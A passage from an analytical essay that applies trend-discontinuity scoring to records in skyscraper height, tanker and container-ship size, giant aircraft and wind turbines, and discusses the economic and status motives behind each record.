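Helsley and Strange cite gaps in city skylines as evidence for the model. In the twenty largest American cities, the tallest building was on average 27 metres taller than the second tallest, or about 11 percent of its height. The Sears Tower in Chicago was 96 metres taller than any other building in the city. Ordinary urban economics predicts similar heights on neighbouring plots, so these gaps are surprising if rents alone determine height.

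These gaps are weaker evidence of a contest than they look, because the scarcity of large plots and differences in developers' timing and costs would also produce gaps. Helsley and Strange accept that such factors may explain some of the pattern but think the gaps are too large for them to explain it all. Barr (2019) replies that the model proves only that a contest could produce such buildings, and cannot establish what their builders wanted. Historians have to look for evidence of those motives in what the builders said and did.

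### Singer, Metropolitan Life and Woolworth

The Singer sewing-machine company announced a tower in Lower Manhattan in February 1906. According to Helsley and Strange, Singer doubled the height it had first planned to make sure the tower would be the tallest building. Eleven months after Singer's announcement, the Metropolitan Life insurance company announced a taller tower. Singer's building opened in 1908 at 187 metres, and Metropolitan Life's reached 213 metres in 1909.

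Frank Woolworth, who owned a chain of discount stores, then revised his plans to beat Metropolitan Life. His building opened in 1913 at 241 metres. He told the builder Louis Horowitz that the publicity would be worth far more than any loss on the building. Every newspaper would report the opening, and every guidebook would print the company's name.

AI Impacts puts the Singer Building 383 years ahead of the trend and the Metropolitan Life Tower 320 years ahead. They get these scores only because the series excludes structures that are not buildings, such as the 169-metre Washington Monument and the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower had stood at 300 metres since 1889, so neither skyscraper set a record for structures.

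The Singer Building's predecessor as tallest building was Philadelphia City Hall, at 167 metres, so the new record was only about 20 metres higher. To turn 20 metres into 383 years, the earlier record must have been growing by about 5 centimetres a year. That is a reasonable description of centuries of masonry towers but a poor one of steel-framed offices. New York's World Building had reached about 94 metres in 1890 and its Park Row Building about 119 in 1899. Measured against those two, the calculation is:

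prior rate = (119 − 94) / 9 = 2.8 metres a year

years ahead = (187 − 119) / 2.8 − 9 = 15

Steel frames and electric lifts had already changed the trend in the height of office buildings, but the record for all buildings did not reflect this until offices became taller than the old masonry towers. Grace did not count either skyscraper as a robust discontinuity.

The next record, set by the Woolworth Building, was not ahead of the trend. Metropolitan Life had surpassed Singer by 27 metres after one year, and Woolworth added 28 metres in four. If the trend starts with Singer, Woolworth came about three years later than the trend predicts.

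### Chrysler's hidden spire and the Empire State Building

The race of 1929 to 1931 began with the Chrysler Building in midtown Manhattan and the Manhattan Company Building at 40 Wall Street. Their architects, William Van Allen and H. Craig Severance, were former partners who had become bitter rivals. Walter Chrysler, the car manufacturer, wanted a building taller than the Eiffel Tower. Helsley and Strange give the successive heights:

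| Building and stage | Height |
|---|---|
| Chrysler, first plan | 809 ft (247 m) |
| Manhattan Company, first plan | 840 ft (256 m) |
| Chrysler, revised plan | 925 ft (282 m) |
| Manhattan Company, final height | 927 ft (283 m) |
| Chrysler, with spire | 1,048 ft (319 m) |
| Empire State, planned roof | 1,050 ft (320 m) |
| Empire State, with mast | 1,250 ft (381 m) |

Severance added storeys until his building was two feet taller than Chrysler's revised plan. He did not know that Van Alen had designed a spire, which workers secretly assembled inside the Chrysler Building and raised through the top in October 1929.

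The investors behind the Empire State Building, led by John Raskob and Pierre du Pont of General Motors, then had a planned lead of about two feet. They feared that Chrysler would build higher, so they added a mast at a cost of more than $750,000. It was supposedly for mooring airships, but no airship service ever used it.

AI Impacts puts the Empire State Building 10 years ahead among buildings and 19 years ahead among freestanding structures. The whole of both jumps comes from the mast. For standing structures, with a trend starting in 1874, the calculation is:

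prior rate = (319 − 147.3) / 56 = 3.07 metres a year

years ahead = (381 − 319) / 3.07 − 1 = 19

At its planned roof height, the building would have been about a metre taller than the Chrysler Building and would not have been ahead of the trend.

The mast fits the idea of building high enough to deter a rival, and the Empire State Building kept the title for about four decades. But deterrence does not fully explain why it kept the title so long. The Depression left more than forty of the building's floors vacant, and few developers in the 1930s would have wanted to build higher even if the record had been much lower. When the World Trade Center was about to pass it, the Empire State Building's owners still cared enough about the title to study adding 11 storeys.

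### How much height comes from status

In a 2008 draft, Barr tried to measure the effect of status on building height. He collected data on 458 Manhattan skyscrapers of at least 100 metres, completed between 1895 and 2004, and estimated how their heights varied with plot size, location, zoning rules, construction costs, interest rates, population and office employment. These factors explained 41 percent of the variation in height. Adding four measures of status raised this to 57 percent.

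Barr used the first set of factors to predict an economic height for each building. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Building | Actual floors | Predicted floors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer (1908) | 47 | 29 | 18 |
| Woolworth (1913) | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| 40 Wall Street (1930) | 70 | 41 | 29 |
| Chrysler (1930) | 77 | 40 | 37 |
| Empire State (1931) | 102 | 48 | 54 |
| One World Trade Center (1972) | 110 | 70 | 40 |

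The differences include everything the first set of factors missed, so they don't directly measure ambition. For Clark and Kingston's plot in 1929, a version of the same method predicts 41 floors, but their detailed accounts gave 63. The Empire State Building, on a slightly larger plot, is still 39 floors taller than that.

Barr also estimated that builders who set a world record added about 32 floors beyond the economic height. This result is partly circular, because a building can only hold the record if it is unusually tall. His more interesting finding is that builders responded to the skyline around them, adding about 15 floors by the end of the century so that their buildings would stand out. But the statistical evidence for this effect is weak, and the average height of the skyline rose alongside improvements in construction that Barr could not measure directly.

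*Skyscrapers and the Skyline* (Barr 2010) found that the number of skyscrapers finished in Manhattan each year and their average height were consistent with developers maximising profit. But *Skyscraper Height* (Barr 2012), the published version of the 2008 draft, compared individual buildings with their neighbours and found competition over height, especially during booms. *Skyscrapers and Skylines* (Barr 2013) also found competition between cities, with New York and Chicago each building higher when the other did. *The economics of China's between-city height competition* (Lu 2023) models Chinese cities as bidders in an auction where even the losers pay, the same form as Helsley and Strange's contest.

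Average building heights can follow rents even when a few buildings are far taller than rents would explain. In an article for LSE, Ahlfeldt and Barr report that the height of the tallest building completed worldwide each year grew by about 1.3 percent annually between 1900 and 2019. They take this steady trend as a sign that economic forces drive height. In a companion article for VoxEU, they add that some buildings are much taller than the trend and remain among the tallest for a very long time.

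### Do record towers foretell recessions?

If builders overreach when credit is easy to get, a new height record might be a sign of a coming crash. Andrew Lawrence, an economist at Barclays, popularised this idea with his "Skyscraper Index", a timeline of record towers and financial crises. The Empire State Building opened during the Depression, and the Burj Khalifa opened just after the crisis of 2008.

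In *Skyscraper Height and the Business Cycle*, Barr, Mizrach and Mundra (2014) tested whether record buildings track the business cycle, using 14 from 1890 to 2010. Developers announced ten of them while the American economy was growing, but the gap between the announcement and the nearest economic peak ranged from zero to 45 months. Only seven opened during a downturn. Some opened within a month of the economy's low point, and one opened 54 months before it.

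They then compared income per person with the height of the tallest building completed each year in the United States, Canada, China and Hong Kong. The American data cover 14 cities from 1885 to 2009. The comparison used a Granger test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves forecasts of a second series based on the second's own past values.

| Place and period | Does height help predict income? (p-value) | Does income help predict height? (p-value) |
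|---|---|---|
| United States, 1885–2009 | no (0.67) | yes (0.01) |
| Canada, 1922–2008 | no (0.16) | yes (below 0.01) |
| China, 1972–2008 | no (0.28) | yes (below 0.01) |
| Hong Kong, 1950–2008 | no, but close (0.07) | yes (0.04) |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and the study counted values below 0.05 as evidence of one. It also found that height and income move together over the long run. In the United States, a 1 percent rise in income per person goes with a rise of about 0.43 percent in the height of the year's tallest building.

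The annual data are good evidence that skyscrapers in general follow the economy. They are weaker evidence about world records, because in most years the tallest building does not set one. The 14 record cases are too few to rule out a weak link between records and recessions. But the intervals between record towers and recessions vary by years, so a forecaster could not have used the towers to predict when a recession would come.

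### The Burj Khalifa

Emaar Properties, a developer in which the Dubai government held a large stake, announced the Burj Khalifa in February 2003 and opened it in January 2010. At 828 metres, it was 63 percent taller than Taipei 101, the previous tallest building. Emaar kept the final height secret during construction, partly because it worried about how rival builders might use the information.

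Wind is the main structural problem at such heights, as it was for the Eiffel Tower. A wider base helps a building resist wind, but widening an office block leaves much of the floor far from any window. The architect Adrian Smith and the engineer William Baker, then at the American firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, solved this with a buttressed core. Three narrow wings extend from a six-sided concrete core, forming a Y-shaped floor plan. The core resists twisting, and the concrete walls of each wing brace it against bending. At least one wing helps to prop up the others, whatever direction the wind comes from.

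The wings give the tower a wide stance while keeping rooms close to windows, which suits flats and hotels better than large offices. They also step back at different heights, and this changing shape prevents the wind from forming regular eddies along the whole height of the tower. Such eddies could make the building sway in rhythm.

The design removed one limit on height, but cost was still a constraint. Barr puts the Burj Khalifa's construction cost at $1.5 billion, or about $9 million a floor. The Shanghai Tower, finished in 2015, cost about twice as much per floor. Cheap labour helped keep costs down in Dubai. Emaar also benefited from owning the land around the tower, where it was building a district of flats, hotels and shops. It sold many of the flats before building them. If the tower's fame raised nearby property prices, Emaar received much of the gain.

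In Helsley and Strange's terms, a developer with a whole district to sell values the prize for being tallest more than one with a single plot does. Barr lists similar motives for public officials, who may support a tower to attract tourists, start a new business district or advertise a city to foreign investors. It is hard to tell how much of the district's value came from the tower, and therefore whether the Burj Khalifa was taller than was best for its owner. Dubai's finances were strained by the time the tower opened. In December 2009 Abu Dhabi provided $10 billion, largely to rescue the state company Dubai World. At the opening, Dubai's ruler renamed the tower from Burj Dubai to Burj Khalifa, after Abu Dhabi's ruler.

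AI Impacts scores the Burj Khalifa at 90 years among buildings but only 32 to 35 among freestanding structures. The following rates reproduce its scores:

| Series | Previous record | Start of the trend | Prior rate (m a year) | Calculation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Taipei 101, 509.2 m, 2004 | Singer Building, 1908 | 3.36 | 318.8 / 3.36 − 5 | 90 |
| Freestanding, all-time | CN Tower, 553.3 m, 1975 | Washington Monument, 1884 | 4.22 | 276.5 / 4.22 − 34 | 32 |
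| Freestanding, standing | CN Tower, 553.3 m, 1975 | St Nikolai, 1874 | 4.02 | 276.5 / 4.02 − 34 | 35 |

Toronto's CN Tower, built for broadcasting, had raised the record for freestanding structures to 553 metres long before any building came near that height. About half of the difference between the scores comes from waiting time, since the CN Tower's record was 34 years old and Taipei 101's was five. The rest arises because the CN Tower was taller and the freestanding record had grown faster in earlier years. AI Impacts finds no jump of ten years or more if the series includes guyed masts.

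The size of the Burj Khalifa's lead also depends on the curve used to extrapolate earlier records. From the Singer Building to Taipei 101, the building record grew by about 1 percent a year. Extrapolating that percentage growth puts the Burj Khalifa about 41 years ahead instead of 90, which is still a clear jump among buildings.

### Counting only occupied floors

In 2013 the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which ranks the world's tallest buildings, published a study of what it called vanity height, the distance between a building's highest occupied floor and its architectural top. The Burj Khalifa, which is topped by a spire, had a vanity height of 244 metres, or 29 percent of its total height. Its highest occupied floor was at about 584 metres.

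Other buildings have spires too, so a fair comparison must use occupied floors throughout. By that measure the previous record belonged to the Shanghai World Financial Center, whose top floor opened at 474 metres in 2008. If the trend starts in 1908 with the full 187 metres of the Singer Building, the calculation is:

prior rate = (474 − 187) / 100 = 2.87 metres a year

years ahead = (584 − 474) / 2.87 − 1 = 37

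Singer's highest occupied floor was lower than its roof. Assuming it was at 150 metres raises the prior rate and reduces the jump to 33 years. Starting with the Empire State Building in 1931, whose top floor is at 373 metres, gives a jump of 83 years, compared with 177 years by architectural height. The spire and the choice of Taipei 101 as predecessor therefore account for more than half of the jump on any of these baselines, but a substantial jump remains.

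Vanity height, the space above a building's top floor, can be useful. Barr notes that it often holds machinery, and some towers need dampers there to reduce sway. He also argues that a spire can be a fairly cheap way to make a building stand out, with little effect on traffic or shadows. But cheap spires make it harder to measure progress by height records, because a builder can raise the record by tens of metres without adding usable space, as Chrysler and Raskob did.

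### The Jeddah Tower

The Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, designed by Adrian Smith and his partner Gordon Gill, will probably be the next tallest building in the world. It should be about 1,000 metres tall. Work resumed in 2025 after a pause of about six years. Kim (2026) reports in *Future world’s tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* that by late October 2026 the tower had reached its 121st floor, at 484 metres, and was rising by about four floors a month. At the start of December, TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026) still listed 500 metres as an upcoming milestone.

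The project's structural engineer expects the frame to reach its full height around the end of 2028. The planned height could change before then. *Tall Tales of Transformation* (2023), a study in the Council's journal, examined 35 buildings whose height changed by at least 50 metres after construction began. All five changes of 150 metres or more were cuts. Developers of the Suzhou Zhongnan Center in China, for example, cut its planned height from 729 metres to 499 and then put the project on hold.

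If the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 metres in 2028, its score in the building series will be:

prior rate = (828 − 186.57) / (2009 − 1908) = 6.35 metres a year

years ahead = (1,000 − 828) / 6.35 − 19 = 8

The Burj Khalifa nearly doubled the prior rate of progress, from 3.36 to 6.35 metres a year, and its record will have stood for 19 years by the time the first kilometre-high building breaks it. That building would therefore fall just short of the ten-year threshold, even though it would add 172 metres to the record. Taipei 101 scored 13 years by adding 57 metres.

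| Assumption changed | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Jeddah Tower finished in 2029 | 7 |
| Burj Khalifa dated to its opening in 2010 | 9 |
| Trend starts with Metropolitan Life in 1909, Burj Khalifa dated to 2010 | 10 |
| Waiting time not subtracted | 27 |
| Prior rate excludes the Burj Khalifa's jump | 32 |
| Exponential trend | 6 years late |
| Freestanding structures, all-time | 13 |
| Freestanding structures, standing | 15 |

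A ten-year cutoff is too sharp for a record with so few entries. Among buildings, small changes in dates can move the score across it. Among freestanding structures, the tower would count as a discontinuity, because those series start earlier and their rates of growth before the tower are lower, at 5.1 to 5.3 metres a year.

Much of the new height will again be empty. The spire starts at about 670 metres, so roughly the top third of the tower will be above the main floors. An observation terrace will be at about 630 metres. If the highest occupied floor is between those two levels, the jump in occupied height will be between seven years behind and three years ahead of the previous trend.

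The Burj Khalifa has held the title for almost 17 years, about as long as the Woolworth Building did but less than half as long as the Empire State Building. The second-tallest completed building, in Kuala Lumpur, is 679 metres tall, 149 metres shorter than the Burj Khalifa. The Jeddah Tower has the same kind of three-winged plan as the Burj Khalifa, so Smith and Baker's design was useful for more than one building. But Smith is the architect of both towers, and each had wealthy backers who wanted the title. Smith's partner, Gill, told *Newsweek* in 2026 that height was no longer his main goal and that architects should concentrate on improving existing buildings.

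## Tankers, aircraft, wind turbines and masts: when greater size pays

Owners of tankers, wind turbines and broadcasting masts have usually cared more about the cost per ton, kilowatt-hour or viewer than about holding a record. They built larger ones while this lowered the unit cost and stopped when ports, materials or demand limited further growth. The backers of the largest aircraft, by contrast, wanted each one for a single special task.

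AI Impacts scored only one of the structures and machines in this section, a television mast in North Dakota. The other years-ahead figures are new calculations using its formula. Most are rough because they are based on only a handful of earlier records.

### What a larger tanker saves

A tanker's deadweight is the weight of cargo, fuel and stores that it can carry. Most of its costs grow more slowly than that. A larger ship needs few extra crew, its hull needs less steel per ton of cargo, and, as Brunel argued for steamships, it burns less fuel per ton. Bernacki (2021), in *Revealing the Impact of Increased Tanker Size on Shipping Costs*, gives average daily costs from 2010:

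| Cost per day (€) | 62,500-ton tanker | 260,000-ton tanker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 2,369 | 2,808 | 1.2 |
| Other running costs and margin | 7,909 | 13,205 | 1.7 |
| Loan repayments and interest | 12,179 | 24,357 | 2.0 |
| Ports and canals | 3,025 | 6,286 | 2.1 |
| Fuel | 11,154 | 29,480 | 2.6 |
| Total | 36,636 | 76,136 | 2.1 |
| Cargo (tons) | 59,404 | 256,626 | 4.3 |

In the mid-1960s the Suez Canal could take loaded tankers of up to about 60,000 tons, so the smaller ship is roughly the largest that could use it. The voyage from Kuwait to Rotterdam is 6,572 miles through the canal and 11,418 around Africa, according to Naval Gazing's *Merchant Ships* (2020). Both tankers sail at 15 knots, or 360 nautical miles a day:

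cost per ton = daily cost × miles / (360 × cargo)

smaller tanker through Suez: 36,636 × 6,572 / (360 × 59,404) = €11.26

larger tanker around Africa: 76,136 × 11,418 / (360 × 256,626) = €9.41

The larger tanker delivers oil 16 percent more cheaply, even though its voyage is 74 percent longer. The comparison excludes time in port and the empty return voyage. It also assumes a full ship, and the larger tanker loses its advantage if it sails less than 84 percent full.

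The savings shrink as ships grow. Bernacki fits a straight line to the total daily cost, with a fixed part of €23,193 plus €0.206 per ton of deadweight. On this line, going from 150,000 to 300,000 tons cuts the cost per ton by 21 percent, and going from 300,000 to 565,000 cuts it by another 13 percent. He concludes that the savings probably run out at 250,000 to 300,000 tons, but his line does not support this, because the cost per ton keeps falling as the fixed part is spread over more cargo. His data are good evidence that the savings diminish, but they stop at 260,000 tons, so they are weak evidence about where the savings end.

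### Tankers and the Suez closures

The largest tankers carried about 18,000 tons in 1914 and about 50,000 in 1955. In 1956 the American shipowner Daniel Ludwig launched the Universe Leader, of about 85,000 tons, from a former naval yard at Kure in Japan. The yard had a dock large enough for the battleship Yamato, so Ludwig did not have to build one. On an exponential trend from 1914 to 1955, the calculation is:

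prior rate = ln(50,000 / 18,000) / 41 = 0.0249 a year

years ahead = ln(85,000 / 50,000) / 0.0249 − 1 = 20

The Suez Crisis closed the canal at the end of that year, too late to have caused this jump. But it gave other owners a reason to follow Ludwig, because tankers that had to sail around Africa no longer needed to fit the canal. Ludwig's yard finished the first 100,000-ton tanker in seven months, and it entered service in February 1959, according to T2 Tanker's *Universe Apollo and Universe Daphne*.

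Tankers were also growing before the Suez Canal closed for the second time, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Hoye (1966), in *Big—Bigger—Biggest?*, reported that owners had already ordered thirteen tankers larger than the record holder, the 150,000-ton Tokyo Maru. The closure then created an urgent need for such ships. The shipping consultants H.P. Drewry found that it kept freight rates high for about two and a half years, and owners used the profits to build many more large tankers.

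The table compares the later records with two exponential trends. Deadweights for the first two ships come from The Shipyard Blog's *Knock Nevis*. A minus sign means the ship came later than the trend predicts.

| Year | Tanker | Deadweight (tons) | Years ahead, trend from 1914 | Years ahead, trend from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Idemitsu Maru | 209,413 | 8 | 6 |
| 1968 | Universe Ireland | 331,825 | 8 | 2 |
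| 1971 | Nisseki Maru | about 372,000 | −1 | −2 |
| 1973 | Globtik Tokyo | about 484,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 1976 | Batillus | 553,662 | −1 | −2 |
| 1981 | Seawise Giant, after lengthening | 564,763 | −5 | −5 |

The record deadweight of tankers grew more than fivefold between 1959 and 1976, or about 11 percent a year, but no single record was as much as ten years ahead of the previous trend. The largest tanker ever built was five years behind the trend. The trend changed without a large jump, and ordinary tankers grew as well.

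### The oil shock and the last giants

By 1973 demand for tankers had become a bubble. Orders placed that year equalled half the capacity of the existing fleet, according to Naval Gazing. In October another Middle Eastern war set off an oil crisis. Oil prices soared, demand fell, and some new tankers went from the shipyard into storage and then to the breakers without ever carrying oil.

The record of 1976 reflects what Shell expected in April 1971, when its French branch signed the contract for the Batillus. Workers cut the first steel in January 1975, more than a year after the crisis began. Shell considered cancelling, but the charges would have been heavy and the shipyard would have suffered, so it went ahead and hoped for a better market.

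The Batillus was 414 metres long and, when full, reached 28.5 metres below the surface. Very few ports could take it, among them the new terminal at Antifer, near Le Havre. The ship made 25 voyages from the Persian Gulf to northern Europe. By 1981 it was making only two or three a year, and in 1985 Shell sold it for scrap for less than $8 million. The shipyard built three sister ships, two of which were also scrapped within ten years.

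The Seawise Giant began as a 418,611-ton tanker that a Japanese yard completed in 1979. It vibrated badly in reverse, and the Greek buyer refused it. The Hong Kong shipowner C. Y. Tung bought it and had the yard lengthen it, which added 146,152 tons of capacity. At 458 metres, it was longer than any earlier ship, and it could not pass through the English Channel when fully loaded. Iraqi aircraft bombed it in 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. New owners repaired it, used it for storage from 2004 and sold it for scrap in 2009.

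### Why no larger tanker followed

The Geography of Transport Systems' *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker* attributes the end of growth in tanker size to physical limits. Water depth was a problem. Tankers of more than 260,000 tons bound for Japan had to detour a thousand miles to avoid the shallow Strait of Malacca. But owners had accepted a much longer detour around Africa when the savings were large enough, and oil companies had built new terminals and offshore buoys for deep ships.

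Demand explains more. The Suez Canal reopened in 1975, and by 1980 Egypt had deepened it enough for loaded tankers of about 150,000 tons. By Bernacki's cost figures, a 160,000-ton tanker could take oil to Rotterdam through the canal for €6.22 a ton, a third less than a 260,000-ton ship sailing around Africa. Oil from the North Sea and Alaska also travelled a shorter distance, so large ships' advantage on long voyages mattered less.

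The way companies bought oil changed too. Intercontinent Trading's *Is Really Big Really Beautiful, Or Just Really Big?* (2015), a reprint of an analysis by the shipbroker Clarksons, describes how traders took over cargoes from the major oil companies in the 1980s and shorter routes replaced long ones. The market share of tankers of 200,000 tons and more, which had reached 58 percent by 1979, later fell to 38 percent. Two million barrels, which fill a tanker of about 275,000 tons, became a common size for a single sale (MarineLink, 1999), so a buyer of that much oil had no use for a ship twice as large.

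Glen and Reid estimated tanker costs for 2007 and found almost the same economies of scale as researchers had found in the 1960s and 1970s. They concluded that demand, among other things, determines tanker size. This fits the history well, because if the savings from size hardly changed while growth in the record size fell from 11 percent a year to zero, the savings cannot explain why growth stopped.

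Owners have since built only a few tankers above 320,000 tons. Four ships of about 442,000 tons, finished in 2002 and 2003, are the largest left. By 2020, all the remaining tankers of this size were being used as floating oil stores.

### Container ships and cruise ships

Container lines kept building larger ships for decades after tanker owners stopped. Their measure is the TEU, the space taken up by one twenty-foot container. In 2006 the Danish company Maersk introduced the Emma Maersk, which could carry about 15,000 TEU. The previous record was about 9,600, set earlier that year, and the largest ships of 1972 had carried about 3,000:

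prior rate = ln(9,600 / 3,000) / 34 = 0.0342 a year

years ahead = ln(15,000 / 9,600) / 0.0342 − 0 = 13

The score depends on how one counts containers. Maersk initially rated the ship at 11,000 TEU because it assumed every container was heavily loaded. Using that figure reduces the jump to four years.

Maersk built seven sister ships, and a French rival passed them with a 16,000-TEU ship in 2012. By 2021 shipyards had launched 133 ships of 18,000 to 24,000 TEU. Each new size cut costs enough that competitors had to respond. Drewry estimated that fuel cost $218 per container on Maersk's first 18,270-TEU ship and $333 on a typical 13,100-TEU ship (Maritime Professional, 2013). Part of that 35 percent saving came from a hull designed for lower speeds rather than from size.

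Experts had expected growth to end much earlier. Notteboom and Pallis describe a 1999 survey of container lines in which 78 percent expected ships never to exceed 12,000 TEU. The lines named slow cranes, shallow harbours and short berths as the main obstacles. Ports then dredged, bought larger cranes and lengthened their quays, and usually did not charge the largest ships the full cost. Port limits on ship size can therefore rise if someone other than the shipping lines pays for the work.

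Growth has nevertheless slowed. The largest ships now carry just over 24,300 TEU, according to *Alphaliner*, a September 2026 article in The Maritime Executive about forecasts by the consultancy of that name. They are about 400 metres long and 61 wide, which suits the Suez Canal and the ports on the main routes. Since ships reached those dimensions, designers have found room for only a few hundred more containers. The consultancy thinks fuel prices and carbon taxes could lead to ships of 27,500 TEU by about 2030, but no shipping line has ordered one.

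Other shipping lines are catching up with the record size. Oxford Analytica's *Giant containerships may have reached natural limits* reported that Maersk had decided not to exceed the size of its largest ships, just under 21,000 TEU. But in November 2026 Maersk ordered twelve ships of 24,000 TEU, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maersk Accelerates Expansion by Ordering Its Largest Vessels*.

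Cruise ships also grew in steps, and their owners built more ships of each new size. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *The Largest Available Cruise Ship, 1970-2025* lists maximum passenger numbers of 2,650 for Sovereign of the Seas in 1988, almost 5,000 for Liberty of the Seas in 2007 and 6,780 for Oasis of the Seas in 2009. Oasis was about seven years ahead of an exponential trend through the two earlier ships, and about 13 years ahead of a linear one. Royal Caribbean, which owned all three, built five more ships of the Oasis type, and one of them set a new record in 2022.

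Lower cost per passenger may not be the main reason for this growth. Notteboom and Pallis summarise a study of 246 cruise ships which found that the savings ended between 60,000 and 120,000 gross tons, at most about half the size of today's largest ships. Above that, the price of the ship rose faster than the number of passengers. But the study assumed at most 120 operating days a year, and a ship that sails nearly every week spreads its price over far more passengers. Very large ships also have room for water parks, theatres and ice rinks, which help owners charge higher fares.

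The largest cruise ship is Legend of the Seas, which entered service in July 2026. It measures 248,663 gross tons and carries up to 7,600 passengers (Thakkar, *Find Out How Huge Royal Caribbean's Legend of the Seas Really Is*, 2026). Sloan (2026), in *The biggest cruise ship ever built is about to debut in Europe*, counts it as another record, but it carries no more passengers than Icon of the Seas, the first ship of its type, did in 2024. Three more ships of this type are due between 2028 and 2030 (MarineLink, *Royal Caribbean Welcomes Legend of the Seas*, 2026).

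| Type | Largest ever built | Largest in existence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil tanker | Seawise Giant, 564,763 tons deadweight | TI class, about 442,000 tons deadweight |
| Container ship | just over 24,300 TEU | the same |
| Cruise ship | Legend of the Seas, 248,663 gross tons | the same |
| Any ship, by gross tonnage | Pioneering Spirit (a crane ship), 403,342 | the same |

### Three giant aircraft

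Aircraft are harder to enlarge than ships, because water supports a ship of any weight but an aircraft needs wings to hold it up. If every dimension doubles, weight grows eightfold but wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger copy must take off about 41 percent faster. Designers can avoid this with lighter structures or disproportionately large wings, but very wide wings do not fit ordinary airports, whose largest standard class is for wingspans below 80 metres.

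The Hughes H-4 Hercules, which newspapers called the Spruce Goose, was designed as a wartime transport. German submarines were sinking Allied ships in the Atlantic, so the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser proposed carrying troops and cargo by air. In 1942 the American government gave Kaiser and the aviator Howard Hughes $18 million to build three flying boats, made mostly of wood because aluminium was scarce. Hughes finished only one, partly with his own money and after the war had ended. He flew it once, in November 1947, for about a mile.

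Its wingspan was 97.8 metres. The Convair B-36 bomber had reached 70.1 metres in 1946, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane measured 12.3 metres in 1903. Wingspans had not been growing faster over time, so a linear trend is appropriate:

prior rate = (70.1 − 12.3) / 43 = 1.34 metres a year

years ahead = (97.8 − 70.1) / 1.34 − 1 = 20

Assuming an exponential trend reduces this to seven years. Nobody built a wider aircraft for 72 years. Airlines and air forces wanted faster aircraft that could use runways, and the flying boat was no longer needed once submarines stopped threatening shipping.

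The Soviet government paid for the Antonov An-225 to carry its space shuttle, Buran, and parts of the Energia rocket. Antonov enlarged an existing transport, the An-124, and gave it six engines instead of four. The An-225 first flew in December 1988, a month after Buran had made what turned out to be its only flight into space. It could take off at 600 tonnes, compared with 405 for the An-124 of 1982. If the trend starts with the 180 tonnes for which Hughes designed the H-4, the calculation is:

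prior rate = (405 − 180) / 35 = 6.4 tonnes a year

years ahead = (600 − 405) / 6.4 − 6 = 24

On an exponential trend, the lead is 11 years. Antonov completed one An-225 and left a second unfinished. The first stood idle from 1994 until 2001, when the company returned it to service to carry loads, such as generators, that fitted no other aircraft. This market supported only one such aircraft. Fighting destroyed the An-225 at Hostomel, near Kyiv, in February 2022, and nobody has built a heavier aircraft.

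Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for the Stratolaunch carrier aircraft, which has two fuselages and six engines of a type used on the Boeing 747. He wanted it to release rockets at high altitude. It first flew in April 2019, six months after his death. Its 117-metre wingspan broke the H-4's record, but the linear trend from 1903 to 1947, if extended, would have reached that span 62 years earlier. A new owner bought the company in 2019, gave up the plan to launch satellites and now uses the single aircraft to release hypersonic test vehicles.

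Passenger aircraft are a check on these three cases, because airlines buy them to lower the cost per seat. Airbus built 251 of its A380, which could take off at 575 tonnes. It ended production in 2021, when most airlines preferred smaller twin-engine aircraft, which were easier to fill and could fly directly between more cities. The An-225 was only slightly heavier than the A380, so passenger aircraft came close to its weight within two decades, but they then stopped growing for much the same reason as tankers.

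### Wind turbines that came too early

A wind turbine's power depends on the area its blades sweep and on the wind speed:

power ∝ rotor diameter² × wind speed³

Doubling a wind turbine's rotor diameter quadruples the area it sweeps. If the tower is also twice as high, the wind at the hub is typically about 10 percent faster, so the available power grows about 5.4 times. But a blade with every dimension doubled weighs eight times as much, so the turbine needs nearly 50 percent more blade material for each unit of power. Larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power only if engineers can make blades lighter for their size, or if savings on foundations, cables and maintenance, which are greatest at sea, outweigh the cost of the extra material.

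The American engineer Palmer Putnam designed the first turbine of more than a megawatt, and the S. Morgan Smith Company, a maker of water turbines, paid for it. It began supplying electricity from a hill in Vermont in October 1941, with a 53-metre rotor and a capacity of 1,250 kilowatts. Among earlier machines, a Soviet turbine in Crimea had reached 100 kilowatts in 1931, and Charles Brush's turbine in Cleveland, Ohio, 12 kilowatts in 1888:

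prior rate = ln(100 / 12) / 43 = 0.0493 a year

years ahead = ln(1,250 / 100) / 0.0493 − 10 = 41

The lead is 34 years by rotor diameter. Both figures rest on only two earlier records, so the discovery of another large turbine from before 1941 could change them greatly.

A bearing failed in 1943, and wartime shortages delayed its replacement for two years. In March 1945, after the turbine had run for about 1,100 hours, one of its two eight-ton blades broke off at a point the engineers already knew was weak. The company calculated that more turbines of this kind would cost about 50% more than they were worth to the local utility, and it gave up. Nobody built a more powerful wind turbine until the late 1970s.

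West Germany's research ministry financed an even larger machine, GROWIAN (short for "large wind turbine" in German). It started up near the North Sea coast in 1983 with a capacity of three megawatts and a rotor 100 metres across. Cracks soon appeared in the hub, and it ran for only about 420 hours before its operators took it down in 1988. Some of the power companies involved had doubted from the start that wind power would work, and critics accused them of wanting to prove that it wouldn't.

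GROWIAN was not far ahead of other government prototypes. An American design already had a 91-metre rotor in 1980, so GROWIAN's rotor was six years ahead of a linear trend from the Vermont turbine. GROWIAN was also less powerful than a four-megawatt machine in Wyoming. All these prototypes were much larger and more powerful than the turbines people bought. A typical Danish turbine of the time produced 55 kilowatts with a 15-metre rotor.

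| Year | Turbine | Capacity (MW) | Rotor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Smith-Putnam, prototype | 1.25 | 53 |
| 1983 | GROWIAN, prototype | 3 | 100 |
| 1983 | typical Danish commercial model | 0.055 | 15 |
| 1995 | Nordtank | 1.5 | 60 |
| 2002 | General Electric, offshore | 3.6 | 104 |
| 2014 | Vestas V164 | 8 | 164 |
| 2019 | General Electric Haliade-X | 12 | 220 |
| 2025 | Dongfang Electric | 26 | 310 |

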